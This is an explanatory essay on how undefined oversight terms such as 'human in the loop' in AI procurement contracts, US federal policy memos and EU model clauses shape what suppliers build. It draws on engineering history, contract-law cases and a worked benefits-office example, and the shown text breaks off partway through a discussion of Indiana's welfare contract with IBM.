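# "Human in the loop" in AI contracts and standards: how undefined oversight terms shape what suppliers build

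## What do "human in the loop" and "requirement" mean?

"Human in the loop" describes an automated system that relies on a person at some point in its operation. Governments and companies that buy AI systems write the phrase into their contracts, along with similar terms such as "human oversight" and "human control", usually because they do not want a machine making serious decisions by itself, such as who receives a benefit, who gets a job interview, or what a weapon strikes. Contracts often leave these terms undefined, so the supplier has to decide what the person will do, when, and with what information. How much the phrase restricts those choices depends on what engineers, soldiers and programmers have meant by it, and on how contract wording becomes a product feature.

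### Where the phrase came from

The loop was originally a control loop. A sensor measures what a machine is doing, and a controller compares that with what it should be doing and sends back a correction. In *Human Where?*, Anderson and Fort (2022) searched old technical publications for the term and found its first clear printed use in a 1958 report from the US Naval Research Laboratory, though they suspect engineers were already saying it in the 1940s. Early work focused on missile fire control and treated the human as a component of the loop. Birmingham and Taylor wanted the operator's task to be "no more complex than that of a simple amplifier", because a person who adapts to every machine is hard to model mathematically. Watching the machine for safety was a separate job that the phrase did not cover.

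Spaceflight engineers gave more thought to the pilot's authority. *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems* (Smith, 1967), a NASA contractor report with the volume title "Man in the Loop", modelled the pilot as a reaction delay of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds plus terms for muscle lag and for the way he adjusts to the vehicle. It also listed what a pilot needs to command an automatic system: adequate information, a means of interrupting the automation, and active monitoring of the loop before he takes it over. Smith added that adjusting to a system's behaviour can take 15 to 30 seconds, which may be catastrophic in an emergency. A buyer could check each of those conditions, but the phrase "in the loop" alone doesn't specify any of them.

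Other fields borrowed the words for other purposes. In flight simulation, the purpose was realism. Belsley (1963) insisted in *Man-Machine System Simulation for Flight Vehicles* that a real pilot, not a mathematical model of one, must control the simulated aircraft. Anderson and Fort found "human in the loop" used as a name for simulations of this kind by 1988, and used by machine-learning researchers by 1993 for people who train an algorithm, for instance by labelling examples. Those people may never see the decisions the algorithm makes once it is in use.

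The familiar definitions come from the debate over autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons into three kinds. A weapon with a human in the loop selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. A weapon with a human on the loop does both by itself, but an operator can override it. A weapon with the human out of the loop needs no human input. Human Rights Watch also counted an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that the person was effectively absent.

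The weapons definitions can be generalized to other systems. With a human in the loop, the system cannot complete a decision or action until a person acts. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can watch or intervene. Barshi (2024), writing for air traffic controllers in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, considers being on the loop the tricky position and asks readers to imagine supervising an automatic coffee maker through the night. The supervisor cannot tell when to step in unless the machine shows its current state and the supervisor knows which state should come next.

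These meanings have since merged. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces how the user of an AI agent (software that carries out many-step tasks by itself) has taken on all of these roles: preventing harm, as in aviation; authorising consequential actions, as with weapons; and supplying data for further training, as in machine learning. Official definitions have done little to separate them. In 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI described a human in the loop as someone who can intervene in every decision cycle, but in discussions of weapons that person is called a human on the loop. Anderson and Fort list at least ten published meanings of "human in the loop", including any involvement at all.

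"In the loop" also has an office meaning. Keeping a colleague in the loop means sending them information, normally without expecting them to act on it. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that this sense carries over into the engineering one, so that a person who merely receives reports sounds like a person in control. They add that most deployed decision systems contain no loop, because a claim goes in, a decision comes out, and nothing returns to the starting point. They use "humanwashing" to mean using the phrase to make such a system look safe.

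### Gates and switches

Wilson and colleagues would stop using the metaphor for decision systems of this kind. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, keep the vocabulary but replace the metaphor with a causal question: does the system still produce the decision if the person does nothing?

If the system cannot issue a decision until a person acts, the person is a gate, and the system has a human in the loop. If the system can issue the decision without the person acting, but the person could have stopped or changed it, the person is a switch, and the system has a human on the loop. An older scale of automation places these two arrangements at adjacent levels. At level 5, the computer carries out a suggestion if the human approves; at level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. The scale treats this as one more step towards autonomy, but Baum and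 Laux consider it a change of kind. In practice, if the person is away, a level 5 system waits, while a level 6 system goes ahead when the time runs out.

Human oversight also varies in timing. A person who watches live can stop the current decision. Someone who reads the logs weekly can only improve later decisions, and someone who sets limits in advance shapes what the system may do without seeing individual cases. Baum and Laux count all three as "on the loop", so that phrase is also quite vague.

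None of this yet amounts to oversight. In their definition, a human overseer is systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor the system and intervene in order to substantially reduce its risks. A gate only requires that nothing happens until the person acts, and a click counts as acting. Someone who must approve every decision, but does so without reading any of them, is therefore fully in the loop without overseeing anything. This is nominal review, meaning human review that formally exists but gives the reviewer too little time, information or authority to change the result.

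Human review usually fails for reasons other than the reviewer's laziness. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users of AI agents face so many permission prompts that they stop attending to them. Zhu and Cai (2026) point out in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that prompts can also be too technical or arrive after the meaningful decision. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) classifies such failures, many of them outside the human's control, and warns against scapegoating the human. The supplier and the buyer control the reviewer's screen, workload and timing, which is why Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, urge policymakers to regulate the whole human-machine system instead of just placing a person in it.

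Baum and Laux go further and hold, debatably, that oversight is by definition a switch role, so a person who both makes a decision and checks it has two conflicting jobs. In many offices the caseworker who reads the file is the only check, and it seems odd to deny that her reading is oversight. Baum and Laux do allow one person to hold both roles, but they want a second, independent overseer elsewhere in the organisation, or software that reveals disagreements. In contracts, "human oversight" usually means, more broadly, any supervision meant to reduce a system's risk, whether in or on the loop. Under either definition, a bare gate is not enough to meet requirements such as the EU AI Act's demand for effective oversight.

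### From a sentence to a product

A requirement is a statement in a solicitation, contract or standard that a product or supplier must satisfy. It begins as a need. For example, the head of a benefits office does not want software to turn people away by itself. The office writes that need as a clause in a solicitation, the document that invites suppliers to bid, and the winning supplier signs a contract containing the clause. The supplier's engineers then design screens, queues, permissions and logs to satisfy it. Before paying, the office runs an acceptance test, which the product must pass. If the product fails, the office's remedies are to demand repairs, withhold payment, end the contract or claim damages.

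People at each stage work mostly from the text that the previous stage gave them. An engineer at a subcontractor sees the clause but not the concern behind it, and a tester can fail the product only for not meeting a written requirement. Problems need to be found before acceptance, because the buyer loses much of its leverage afterward. Under the long-standing US federal inspection clause for fixed-price supplies, acceptance is conclusive except for latent defects, fraud, gross mistakes amounting to fraud, or as the contract otherwise provides. A buyer who discovers after acceptance that the "human in the loop" is only a button may have little recourse.

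The international standard for requirements engineering, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, uses "shall" for binding requirements and "should" for non-binding preferences or goals. A supplier can therefore ignore "the system should keep a human in the loop" and still deliver a conforming product. Replacing "should" with "shall" would make the sentence binding but would not specify what the supplier has to do.

Under ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, every requirement should be verifiable and open to only one interpretation. The standard lists kinds of wording to avoid because nobody can verify them: superlatives such as "best", subjective terms such as "user friendly", loose quantities such as "significant" or "minimal", and loopholes such as "if possible" or "as appropriate". A search for such wording would miss "human in the loop", which contains no subjective term or loophole and sounds like a description of architecture.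 But the noun phrase itself is ambiguous, with the ten or more meanings that Anderson and Fort collected.

A testable condition is a requirement written so that someone could show that a product fails it. It specifies an actor (who must do something), an act (what they must do), a trigger (the event that creates the duty), a threshold (how much, how fast or how often is enough), the evidence that will show whether the requirement was met, and the consequence of failing to meet it. The consequence is often in a general payment clause elsewhere in the contract. If the requirement has no trigger, a supplier can reserve human attention for the easy cases, and if it has no threshold, the supplier can comply with one review a year.

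### One sentence, five benefits systems

A hypothetical benefits office decides 600 claims a day and buys software under the requirement "The system shall keep a human in the loop." A supplier could deliver any of these five products, whose working times are made up but plausible.

| Product | What the person does | If nobody acts | Staff time for 600 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | A caseworker reads the file and records a decision before the software displays its own | Nothing goes out | 200 hours, at 20 minutes each |
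| Recommendation first | A caseworker sees "pay" or "refuse" with a short reason, then accepts or changes it | Nothing goes out | 20 hours, at 2 minutes each |
| Veto window | A supervisor watches the day's decisions and can stop any of them before 5 p.m. | Everything goes out at 5 p.m. | 7 hours, at 42 seconds each |
| Confirm all | A supervisor sees the number of finished decisions and presses one button | Nothing goes out | A few seconds |
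| Training labels | Staff mark a sample of last month's decisions right or wrong, and the supplier retrains the model | Everything goes out at once | None on live claims |

If caseworkers work seven hours a day, full review needs about 29 of them and recommendation first needs three. A bidder offering "confirm all" can promise to free nearly all the caseworkers, and the office has no basis in the sentence for scoring that bid lower.

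Each of the five fits a respectable definition of "human in the loop". Training labels fit the machine-learning sense. The veto window fits the European expert group's 2019 wording, since the supervisor can intervene in every decision. The other three are gates, which fit the strict definition: the system cannot complete a decision until a person acts. But defining the phrase correctly in the contract is not enough. If the office adopted the strict definition, it would rightly exclude the training labels. It would also exclude the veto window, where a supervisor with 42 seconds a claim might at least catch a glaring refusal, yet it would allow the "confirm all" button, because Baum and Laux class a mandatory sign-off as a gate "however routine".

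The two slower gates also differ in where the caseworker starts, which the causal question does not cover. In full review she forms her judgment without the software's influence, but in recommendation first she starts from its answer. Mitchell and colleagues note that people agree with an AI system more readily when they see its decision before forming their own.

"Confirm all" is not always a cheat, though. If 550 of the day's claims are renewals at an unchanged rate, reading each file for 20 minutes would waste most of the office's staff, and Zhu and Cai observe that demanding confirmation of every action can remove the value of delegating it. The office may well want careful review of refusals and a single click for renewals. Its sentence cannot express that. A testable condition can:

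> When the system proposes to refuse, reduce or stop a benefit, a caseworker with authority to decide the claim shall open every document the claimant submitted and record a decision and a reason before the system issues the letter. The office will draw 200 such cases from a 30-day trial. The access log shall show this sequence in at least 198 of them. If the log shows it in fewer, the office may withhold acceptance, and the payment due on acceptance, until the system passes a new trial.

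The veto window, "confirm all" and the training labels now fail. The recommendation-first design also fails unless the supplier adds a document viewer and a log. A supplier may not be able to make caseworkers open documents, since they are the office's employees, but it can build a lock that stops the software from issuing a refusal until the log shows that the caseworker has opened the documents and recorded a reason. None of the five designs had such a lock, and the old sentence gave suppliers no reason to build one.

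A caseworker can meet the new wording by opening every document without reading any of them, so the test doesn't measure whether the review catches errors. The office also had to make a choice that "a human in the loop" had let it avoid. By limiting the duty to refusals, reductions and stoppages, it has put in writing that it will send out other decisions without anyone reading the file.

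## How did oversight phrases get into public contracts?

A public buyer who wants human oversight can borrow wording from ethical principles, government policies and purchasing guidance, or copy a model clause, which is contract wording published for many buyers to use. The wording tends to lose detail by the time it reaches the contract. US federal policy places the oversight duty on the agency and passes very little of it to the supplier. The European model clauses give the supplier a duty but leave the buyer to decide what it consists of.

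### From principle to policy in the United States

Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in December 2020, contains nine principles for federal agencies' use of AI. Under one, agencies should clearly define and assign the human roles and responsibilities in designing, buying and using AI. The principle is broad, but an agency that followed it would have to write down who does what.

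The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for federal agencies, turned the principles into rules. In its 2024 memorandum on the use of AI, M-24-10, OMB told agencies to identify the decisions in which an AI system could not act without additional human oversight. In April 2025, OMB replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which requires agencies to ensure "human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases". Agencies no longer have to identify the decisions, so an inspector has no required list to check and has to argue about what "suitable" means.

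OMB memo M-25-21 defines an AI system as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as civil rights, health and safety, or access to housing and credit. OMB presumes that software for deciding requests for critical federal benefits is high-impact. The memo's glossary defines 19 terms, including "customer experience" and "model weight", but not "human oversight".

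A government-wide policy that covers everything from benefits to industrial robots probably needs a general word like "suitable", because requiring every high-impact system to wait for human approval would sometimes be dangerous. OMB gives the example of an automatic safety mechanism that has to act at once to prevent harm. The general wording becomes a problem if nobody who later applies the policy replaces it with something more specific.

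M-25-21 also contains somewhat more concrete duties that involve people. Agencies must train the staff who operate an AI system to interpret its output. OMB recommends, but does not require, that the training be specific to that system, and each agency decides how often to hold it. Agencies must also carry out periodic human review of how each system is working, "where feasible". People affected by a decision must have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". The international standard for requirements engineering warns against this sort of qualifier because it lets the person under the duty decide whether the duty applies.

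A pilot programme is exempt from the oversight requirement if it is limited in scale and duration, though OMB gives no figure for either, and if the agency's chief AI officer certifies it. The officer can also waive the requirement for a particular system by finding in writing that meeting the requirement would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency normally has to publish a summary of each waiver, which gives outsiders one way to learn that it has dropped human oversight of a system.

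Agencies also have a less visible way to avoid the rules, through the definition of high-impact. OMB says a system can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so adding a person does not by itself exempt it. But a system falls outside the definition if its output is not a "principal basis" for the decision. An agency whose caseworkers approve nearly every recommendation could claim that the caseworkers' judgment is the principal basis and that the software only informs it. Nominal review would then help exempt the system from the requirement for suitable review. For uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact, an official must submit this claim in writing to the chief AI officer, which provides some protection.

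### What reaches the federal contract

All of these duties belong to the agency. The companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), governs what goes into the contract. It covers contracts from solicitations issued from the end of September 2025 onward, and options to extend older contracts after that date. Contracts must have terms on intellectual property, privacy, the cost of switching vendors, and testing and monitoring. The list omits human oversight, which is covered only through a requirement that each contract secure compliance with the "minimum risk management practices" that M-25-21 sets for high-impact uses.

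It is unclear what a supplier should do with that. The practices in M-25-21 are things an agency does, such as training its operators, hearing appeals and deciding what oversight is suitable. If a contract only repeats the cross-reference, the supplier can reasonably reply that oversight is the agency's job, while the agency assumes that the product will support it. They have not agreed on a screen that shows the evidence or a log that records what the reviewer did. A careful agency would add those things itself, but OMB does not tell it to.

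The terms on testing are far more specific. An agency must be able to evaluate the system regularly, for example quarterly. It must use data that it has defined itself and that resembles the data in real use, and the vendor should not be able to see that data. The vendor must provide the access and time that an independent evaluation needs. If the agency lets the vendor run the tests, the results must, where practicable, be detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce.

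OMB can write usable contract terms, but these terms cover the performance of the AI system, and a system can perform well while the oversight of it fails. Suppose the software in a benefits office is right on 95% of claims and the caseworkers approve everything it proposes. The software might well pass its evaluation, even though the human review caught none of its errors. Nothing in M-25-22 stops an agency from testing the caseworkers and the software together. OMB encourages performance-based contracting, in which the agency states the outcome it wants and how it will measure it, but the agency has to think of applying this to the human review.

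Timing makes this harder because an agency must complete an impact assessment before it puts a high-impact system into use, which can be long after it has signed the contract. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has found that agencies and vendors struggle to tell when in a purchase these assessments should take place. If an office discovers during the assessment that every refusal needs a second reader, it may have to ask the supplier to change a finished product. The assessment might not cover the reviewer's role at all, because that role is not one of the seven things OMB requires it to cover, which include costs and data quality. An agency could still describe the role among the planned measures against harm.

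M-25-22 does not apply to national security systems or to common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor that suggests text. It also does not cover AI that a contractor chooses to use while doing other work for the government, such as a chatbot that a consultancy uses to help write a report for an agency. However, OMB tells agencies to consider whether to require disclosure of such use.

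### The European clauses and their blank annex

The European clauses began as standard terms that Amsterdam wrote in 2018 for buying algorithmic systems. Jeroen Naves, of the law firm Pels Rijcken, adapted them for public bodies across the EU in *Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Naves took most of the requirements from the EU AI Act, which legislators were still negotiating, so buyers could put the Act's duties into their contracts before the law applied. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) updated the wording to match the final Act. The clauses are voluntary, and the Commission describes them as a working document that does not reflect its official position.

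Article 7, on human oversight, requires the supplier to design the system so that "it can be effectively overseen by natural persons" while it is in use. This already goes further than the American cross-reference, because it places a duty about the product on the company that builds it. The supplier must also enable the people who oversee the system to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". Some of these are much easier to test a product against than others.

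| What the overseer must be able to do | Could a product fail this as written? |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Not yet. The buyer would have to plant some anomalies and set the share that overseers must notice. |
| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | Hardly. A warning on the screen arguably satisfies it, whether or not anyone pays attention. |
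| Interpret the output correctly | Not yet. The buyer would need sample outputs, an answer key and a pass mark. |
| Disregard, override or reverse an output | Yes, if the control is missing. The clause sets no minimum for the time or authority to use it. |
| Interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | Yes, once the parties agree on what a safe state is. |

An override and a stop button are the easiest abilities for a tester to check, and both are controls on a screen. A supplier could build them, add a page about automation bias to the manual, and reasonably claim to conform. The "confirm all" screen in the benefits office could also pass if it had a way to reverse a decision.

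The missing detail is supposed to go into Annex F. In the published clauses, this annex contains only an instruction to describe the technical and organisational measures the supplier will take to ensure human oversight. The sentence that obliges the supplier to implement those measures is marked "optional", which is odd because the equivalent sentences for transparency and robustness are not. Naves's draft had the same difference, and he does not explain it in his introduction. If the buyer deletes the optional sentence, the contract is left with "effectively overseen" and the five abilities, and keeping the sentence commits the supplier to no specific measures unless the annex is filled in.

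Article 7 also appears to contain a copying error. It requires oversight through "either one or both of the following types of measures", but lists none. In the AI Act, the types are measures the provider builds into the system and measures the organisation using it carries out. Including them would have reminded the buyer that its own staff must do some of the work. The clauses require the supplier to make oversight possible but don't require the buyer to staff it.

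Elsewhere the clauses are strict. Before delivery, the supplier must test whether the system complies with the clauses, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", and the buyer can insist on a test in its own offices. The buyer can audit the supplier once a year, and again after any substantial modification of the system. If an audit finds defects and the supplier does not repair them within a reasonable period, the supplier is in default. But the clauses set no threshold for human oversight, and they do not specify who defines the metrics. If a buyer wrote into Annex F that reviewers must catch at least 80% of the known errors planted in a trial, the provisions on testing, audits and default would help enforce that requirement.

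Naves designed the clauses as a schedule to a longer agreement and left out acceptance, payment and liability, which he expected the main agreement to cover. Failing an oversight test would therefore not by itself affect payment, so the buyer has to make passing the test a condition of acceptance. Otherwise the supplier can announce that the system meets all the agreed conditions, which is how the clauses define "delivery", and the buyer may not properly check whether anyone can oversee the system until an annual audit.

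Buyers of systems that the AI Act does not class as high-risk can use a light version of the model clauses. The Commission released it with the full version and a commentary in its *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses*. The Oregon State Bar compared the two versions and found the same human oversight framework and the same Annex F in both. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the light version omits the buyer's right to audit. Buyers who use it therefore lack the best means of checking the oversight it requires.

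### Should the annex be blank?

In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement-law scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells argues that the 2025 update changed nothing of substance. He had called the 2023 clauses "primarily an empty regulatory shell" because, in his view, they contain no substantive requirements of their own. Article 7 leaves everything that would give its demanding wording practical effect to standards that did not yet exist or to the parties themselves, though he grants that its list of abilities is useful.

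He expects buyers to fill the annexes in one of three ways. They may refer to a technical standard, once one exists. He calls this "regulatory tunnelling", since the real decisions then pass to standards bodies whose procedures, in his view, do not reliably protect the public. Buyers may instead negotiate the annex with the supplier, or ask each bidder to propose its own measures and score the proposals. In all three cases the public buyer adopts rules that someone else has made. A few buyers have the expertise to write a good Annex F, but he argues that they would have written similar clauses anyway. The others risk becoming complacent, because a contract with an article headed "Human oversight" appears to cover the matter.

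The drafters respond that the buyer has to supply the detail. Naves told public bodies to judge for each system whether the clauses were sufficient and proportionate. The Public Buyers Community, the Commission-supported network that published the clauses, invited buyers to customise them to the organisation and the purchase. *Beyond the Buzzwords*, a guide from the European Institute of Public Administration, is also more favourable, and presents the clauses as a push towards having people who monitor a system, spot problems and can step in.

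The drafters are right that no single annex could serve every buyer. A tool that flags parking fines for review and one that ranks patients for urgent care need different reviewers, with different amounts of time and different powers. But instead of leaving Annex F empty, the Commission could have offered several completed examples for different uses and let buyers choose. Sanchez-Graells asks for roughly this, a library of developed options for each annex, and says it would take significant investment. The need for flexibility also does not explain why the sentence that makes the annex binding is optional.

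Sanchez-Graells also wants an independent authority to approve public purchases of AI and certify the standards behind them. That is a much bigger step, and the blank annexes are not enough to show it is needed. His prediction of how buyers will fill them in, which he calls an intuition, could be wrong. Even a capable buyer might save some weeks of work by starting from a ready-made list of topics and an audit clause. The Oregon State Bar calls the clauses "battle-tested" and an emerging standard for private companies, but it mostly cites law firms' recommendations, which do not show what a buyer wrote in Annex F.

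### What public buyers do in practice

Completed annexes from signed contracts would be the best evidence of how oversight phrases got there. Two studies of how purchasing happens in the United States offer less direct evidence.

Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. The interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes, and most interviewees worked in information technology or innovation departments. The researchers found them through professional contacts and then through interviewees' introductions, which they say was important for trust but skewed the sample towards large cities. Ten of the 19 worked for cities of more than 500,000 people. The researchers also read the cities' purchasing handbooks, AI policies and contract templates where they could get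 them. They did not interview vendors, so the results describe only the buyers' side.

Johnson and colleagues' most important finding for oversight clauses is that such a clause may never come up in some purchases. Cities buy AI under the same long-standing rules that they use for pencils and school buses, and those rules let employees acquire products below a set cost without the usual government purchasing checks. AI tools are often cheap or free, so they can enter an office this way. The stakes can still be high, and Johnson and colleagues cite earlier research on public employees using general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT in work as serious as child welfare cases. Without a solicitation, the city has no document in which to ask for a human in the loop.

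When cities do run a formal purchase, they often bargain from a weak position. Five of the seven could not develop their own AI systems. Employees said they knew less about the products than vendors did, had trouble asking more of vendors, and were unsure how to share responsibility for a system after buying it. Some of the cities had started to add AI-specific criteria to their purchasing, but buyers in this position are poorly placed to write an oversight requirement from scratch. These weaknesses make Sanchez-Graells's prediction about public buyers more believable, although he was writing about Europe and the interviews did not test it.

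The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had much better access to contracts. Its *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) covers 13 AI purchases at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. The auditors analysed 44 contracts and agreements. They chose the purchases for variety, so the results do not generalise to all federal buying. They asked how agencies buy AI, what difficulties they meet, and whether they are ready to share what they learn, but did not ask how the contracts describe human review.

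GAO found that companies sometimes brought AI products to agencies that had no specific requirements for AI. By then the supplier has already decided what the reviewer sees and when, so an oversight clause has to fit a finished design. This may become more common, since executive orders in 2025 directed agencies to buy commercial products wherever practicable. Officials also told GAO that they had difficulty getting technical experts, such as data scientists, to evaluate proposals. Without them, an agency may not notice that a bidder's "human oversight" is a single button.

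The 44 contracts and agreements date from September 2018 to February 2025, before OMB issued its purchasing memorandum, so they cannot show whether the memorandum improved the wording.

People outside government have difficulty finding out how oversight phrases got into public contracts. Federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, but the entries are not contracts, and GAO's auditors had to ask officials which of the uses they had found were connected to a contract. For defence, the auditors worked from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. Johnson and colleagues also note that information about how governments buy AI is not always public.

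OMB directed GSA to build an online repository where agencies could share standard contract clauses and other lessons from AI purchases. Officials at all four agencies with purchases in the study, including GSA, told GAO that they were not prepared to contribute, because their policies did not require them to collect such lessons. All four have since agreed to change those policies. The repository is open only to the executive branch, so a city that wanted to copy an oversight clause shared there would have to get it elsewhere.

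## What does an undefined phrase oblige a supplier to do?

An undefined phrase can still bind a supplier. Suppose a contract requires "a human in the loop", and the buyer and the supplier disagree about whether the product has one. In a US federal contract, the contracting officer, who manages the contract for the agency, decides first. The supplier can then take the dispute to a board of contract appeals or a court. Judges follow established rules for interpreting undefined terms. Those rules set a minimum that the supplier has to meet, but it may be low, and a supplier that falls short of it may lose nothing.

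### How a court chooses a meaning

Judges start with a contract's plain language and then look to the whole document for what the parties intended, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Principles Of Contract Interpretation*, an archived guide for government lawyers. Courts reject a reading that leaves some of the words useless, so a supplier whose contract calls for a "human in the loop" cannot deliver a system with no human involvement.

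That still leaves all five of the benefits systems described earlier, from full review to training labels. A judge would look for clues elsewhere in the contract. If the office wrote that three caseworkers would handle all 600 claims a day, it almost certainly did not mean full review, which needs about 29 caseworkers.

A trade may also use a term in a special sense. In *TEG-Paradigm Environmental, Inc. v. United States* (2006), the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in federal contract disputes, had to interpret a cleaning standard. The US housing department had hired TEG to strip asbestos from two San Francisco apartment towers before their demolition. TEG had to clean until an inspection contractor could see "no traces of debris or residue". It argued that this did not cover the pores and cracks in the concrete.

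The court held that dust visible in a crack counted as visible dust. The contract did not define "debris" or "residue", so the court took their meaning from an industry standard, under which any dust that inspectors find is assumed to contain asbestos. TEG also offered an expert from the committee responsible for such standards, who thought it unreasonable to make a contractor chisel away concrete. The court gave this opinion no weight, because trade practice can explain a term of art but cannot make a clear clause ambiguous.

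Trade usage would help less with "human in the loop", because a weapons engineer and a machine-learning engineer could each point to a different meaning in their own field.

In the asbestos case, TEG had submitted a detailed work plan before it won the contract, and the department had physically attached the plan to the contract. The court still held that the plan was not part of the contract, since nothing in the contract incorporated it. An AI supplier's proposal may likewise describe a review process with trained reviewers and a well-designed screen. Unless the contract incorporates that description, the buyer may be left with only the undefined phrase.

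If these methods leave two reasonable readings, courts normally choose the one less favourable to the party that wrote the clause, a rule called *contra proferentem*. Public buyers usually write their own solicitations, so the rule tends to favour suppliers. A supplier that priced its bid on the "confirm all" button could win under this rule if a judge found its reading reasonable.

US law limits this advantage. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Ambiguities* distinguishes a patent ambiguity, which is glaring, from a latent one, which a reasonable bidder could miss. A bidder must ask about a patent ambiguity before bidding if it wants to rely on its own reading later. A contract-appeal decision published by USPS (2020) requires the contractor to show that its reading was reasonable and that it either asked about the ambiguity or had no obvious reason to.

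The Federal Circuit's *Korte Construction Co. v. Secretary of the Army* (2026) shows how this can go wrong for a supplier. Korte won a contract of about $72.8 million to build at an Air Force base in Oklahoma. The specification called for Korte to extend the base-wide chilled-water piping to the edge of a hangar, but the base had no such system. Korte assumed this was a mistake and did not ask about it. The Army later deleted the chilled-water work and took back $493,639.43 for it. Korte objected that the contract had never required the work.

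The court sided with the Army because Korte's reading gave no meaning to an express requirement and the drawings showed the pipes. Any ambiguity was patent, and Korte had admitted noticing the supposed mistake while working out its price, so it should have asked.

It is hard to predict whether a judge would call "human in the loop" a latent or a patent ambiguity. The phrase doesn't contradict anything else in a typical contract and sounds like a technical term, which suggests a latent one. But an AI company that has followed the public debate about the phrase would struggle to claim it saw only one meaning, so its safest course is to ask the buyer what the phrase means.

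Asking can also improve the contract. The solicitation TEG bid on originally had two cleaning standards, a strict one for crumbly asbestos and a looser one that let material stay in pores and cracks. Bidders asked which applied to the outside walls, and the government replaced both with the single strict standard. The court later used TEG's question as evidence that TEG had understood the difference. A bidder that asks what the human must do may get a more expensive requirement than it hoped for, but it can include that cost in its price.

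### When breaking the promise costs nothing

A buyer gains little from a contract term that means what the buyer wants if the supplier has no reason to comply with it. In *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, Scott and Triantis (2006) show when a term changes what a seller does, using the example of a product that can have an ordinary or a premium finish. The premium finish costs the seller $200 more and is worth $400 more to the buyer, so the contract sets damages of $400 for leaving it off.

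Courts make mistakes, so neither choice is free of risk. If the seller leaves off the premium finish, it has a 75% chance of having to pay, which gives an expected cost of $300. If it applies the finish, a court might still wrongly find against it. As long as the chance of that is below 25%, the expected cost is below $100. Applying the finish then saves the seller more than $200 in expected damages, which makes it worth the extra cost. In general, leaving aside legal fees, the seller performs when

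(*p*₁ − *p*₂) × *D* > *c*

where *p*₁ is the chance of having to pay after breaking the promise, *p*₂ is the chance of having to pay after keeping it, *D* is the damages, and *c* is the extra cost of keeping it.

The same reasoning applies to the benefits office. Suppose the lock that holds back a refusal until a caseworker has opened the documents costs the supplier $200,000 to build, and the supplier owes $400,000 if it fails to provide proper human review. An acceptance test that usually catches a missing lock, and rarely fails a product that has one, makes the lock worth building. Without the test and the access log, nobody can easily tell whether caseworkers open the documents, so the supplier is about as likely to owe damages with the lock as without it. The difference between *p*₁ and *p*₂ is then close to zero, and raising the damages hardly helps.

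A duty to report matters for the same reason once the office has accepted the system. If the supplier has to send monthly figures on how long reviewers spend on a result and how often they change it, the office may notice that review has become nominal before a scandal reveals it.

The damages can also be close to zero. If the contract ties no payment to human oversight, the office has to prove what the missing oversight cost it. Most of the harm from a careless refusal falls on the claimant, who is not a party to the contract, and the office may even have saved money.

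A vague phrase also leaves a supplier unsure whether a court will find even a careful review process careful enough. That raises *p*₂ and gives the supplier less reason to build one. Most disagreements will never reach a judge. The procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman argues that suppliers apply AI clauses inside their own systems before any dispute arises, so the supplier's reading applies until somebody challenges it.

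### Indiana v. IBM

Indiana's contract with IBM had both broad aims and numeric measures, and three courts disagreed about how to use them. In December 2006 the state agreed to pay IBM $1.3 billion over ten years to modernise what its governor called "America's worst welfare system". People would apply online or by telephone instead of meeting a caseworker, and central staff would decide their claims. The contract was more than 160 pages long, plus exhibits, schedules and appendices.

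The contract listed aims such as accurate and timely decisions and better access to services as "Policy Objectives". The parties had to read any vague wording elsewhere in the contract consistently with these objectives. But the objectives could not "change or expand" IBM's obligations unless both sides agreed.

A separate section listed eight standards for measuring IBM's performance. Some were routine, such as keeping to schedules and sending accurate reports. Two were much looser: the state's own determination that IBM's work was satisfactory, and IBM's efforts to help the state achieve the Policy Objectives. A schedule to the contract tied payments to particular measures. The measures of IBM's processing accuracy would apply only once the new system was running in every county, which never happened. The parties agreed to apply some of the other measures earlier.

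IBM's system had trouble from the start, with late decisions and problems at the call centres. It reached 59 of Indiana's 92 counties. The recession more than doubled unemployment, floods hit Indiana, and the state expanded IBM's work eleven times. In March 2009 Indiana sent IBM a list of 36 problems. IBM replied that many of them did not relate to any measure in the contract, though it agreed to work on them. In October the state announced that it was ending the contract because of IBM's failures, and in May 2010 each side sued the other.

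Indiana had to prove a breach that was "material considering this Agreement as a whole". In July 2012 the trial judge, David Dreyer, ruled that it had not, and IBM came out about $52 million ahead. "Neither party deserves to win this case," Dreyer wrote, as Law360 (2012) reported. He accepted that IBM kept missing its timeliness targets. But IBM had paid the sums the contract set for missing them, and Dreyer treated those payments as an alternative way of performing.

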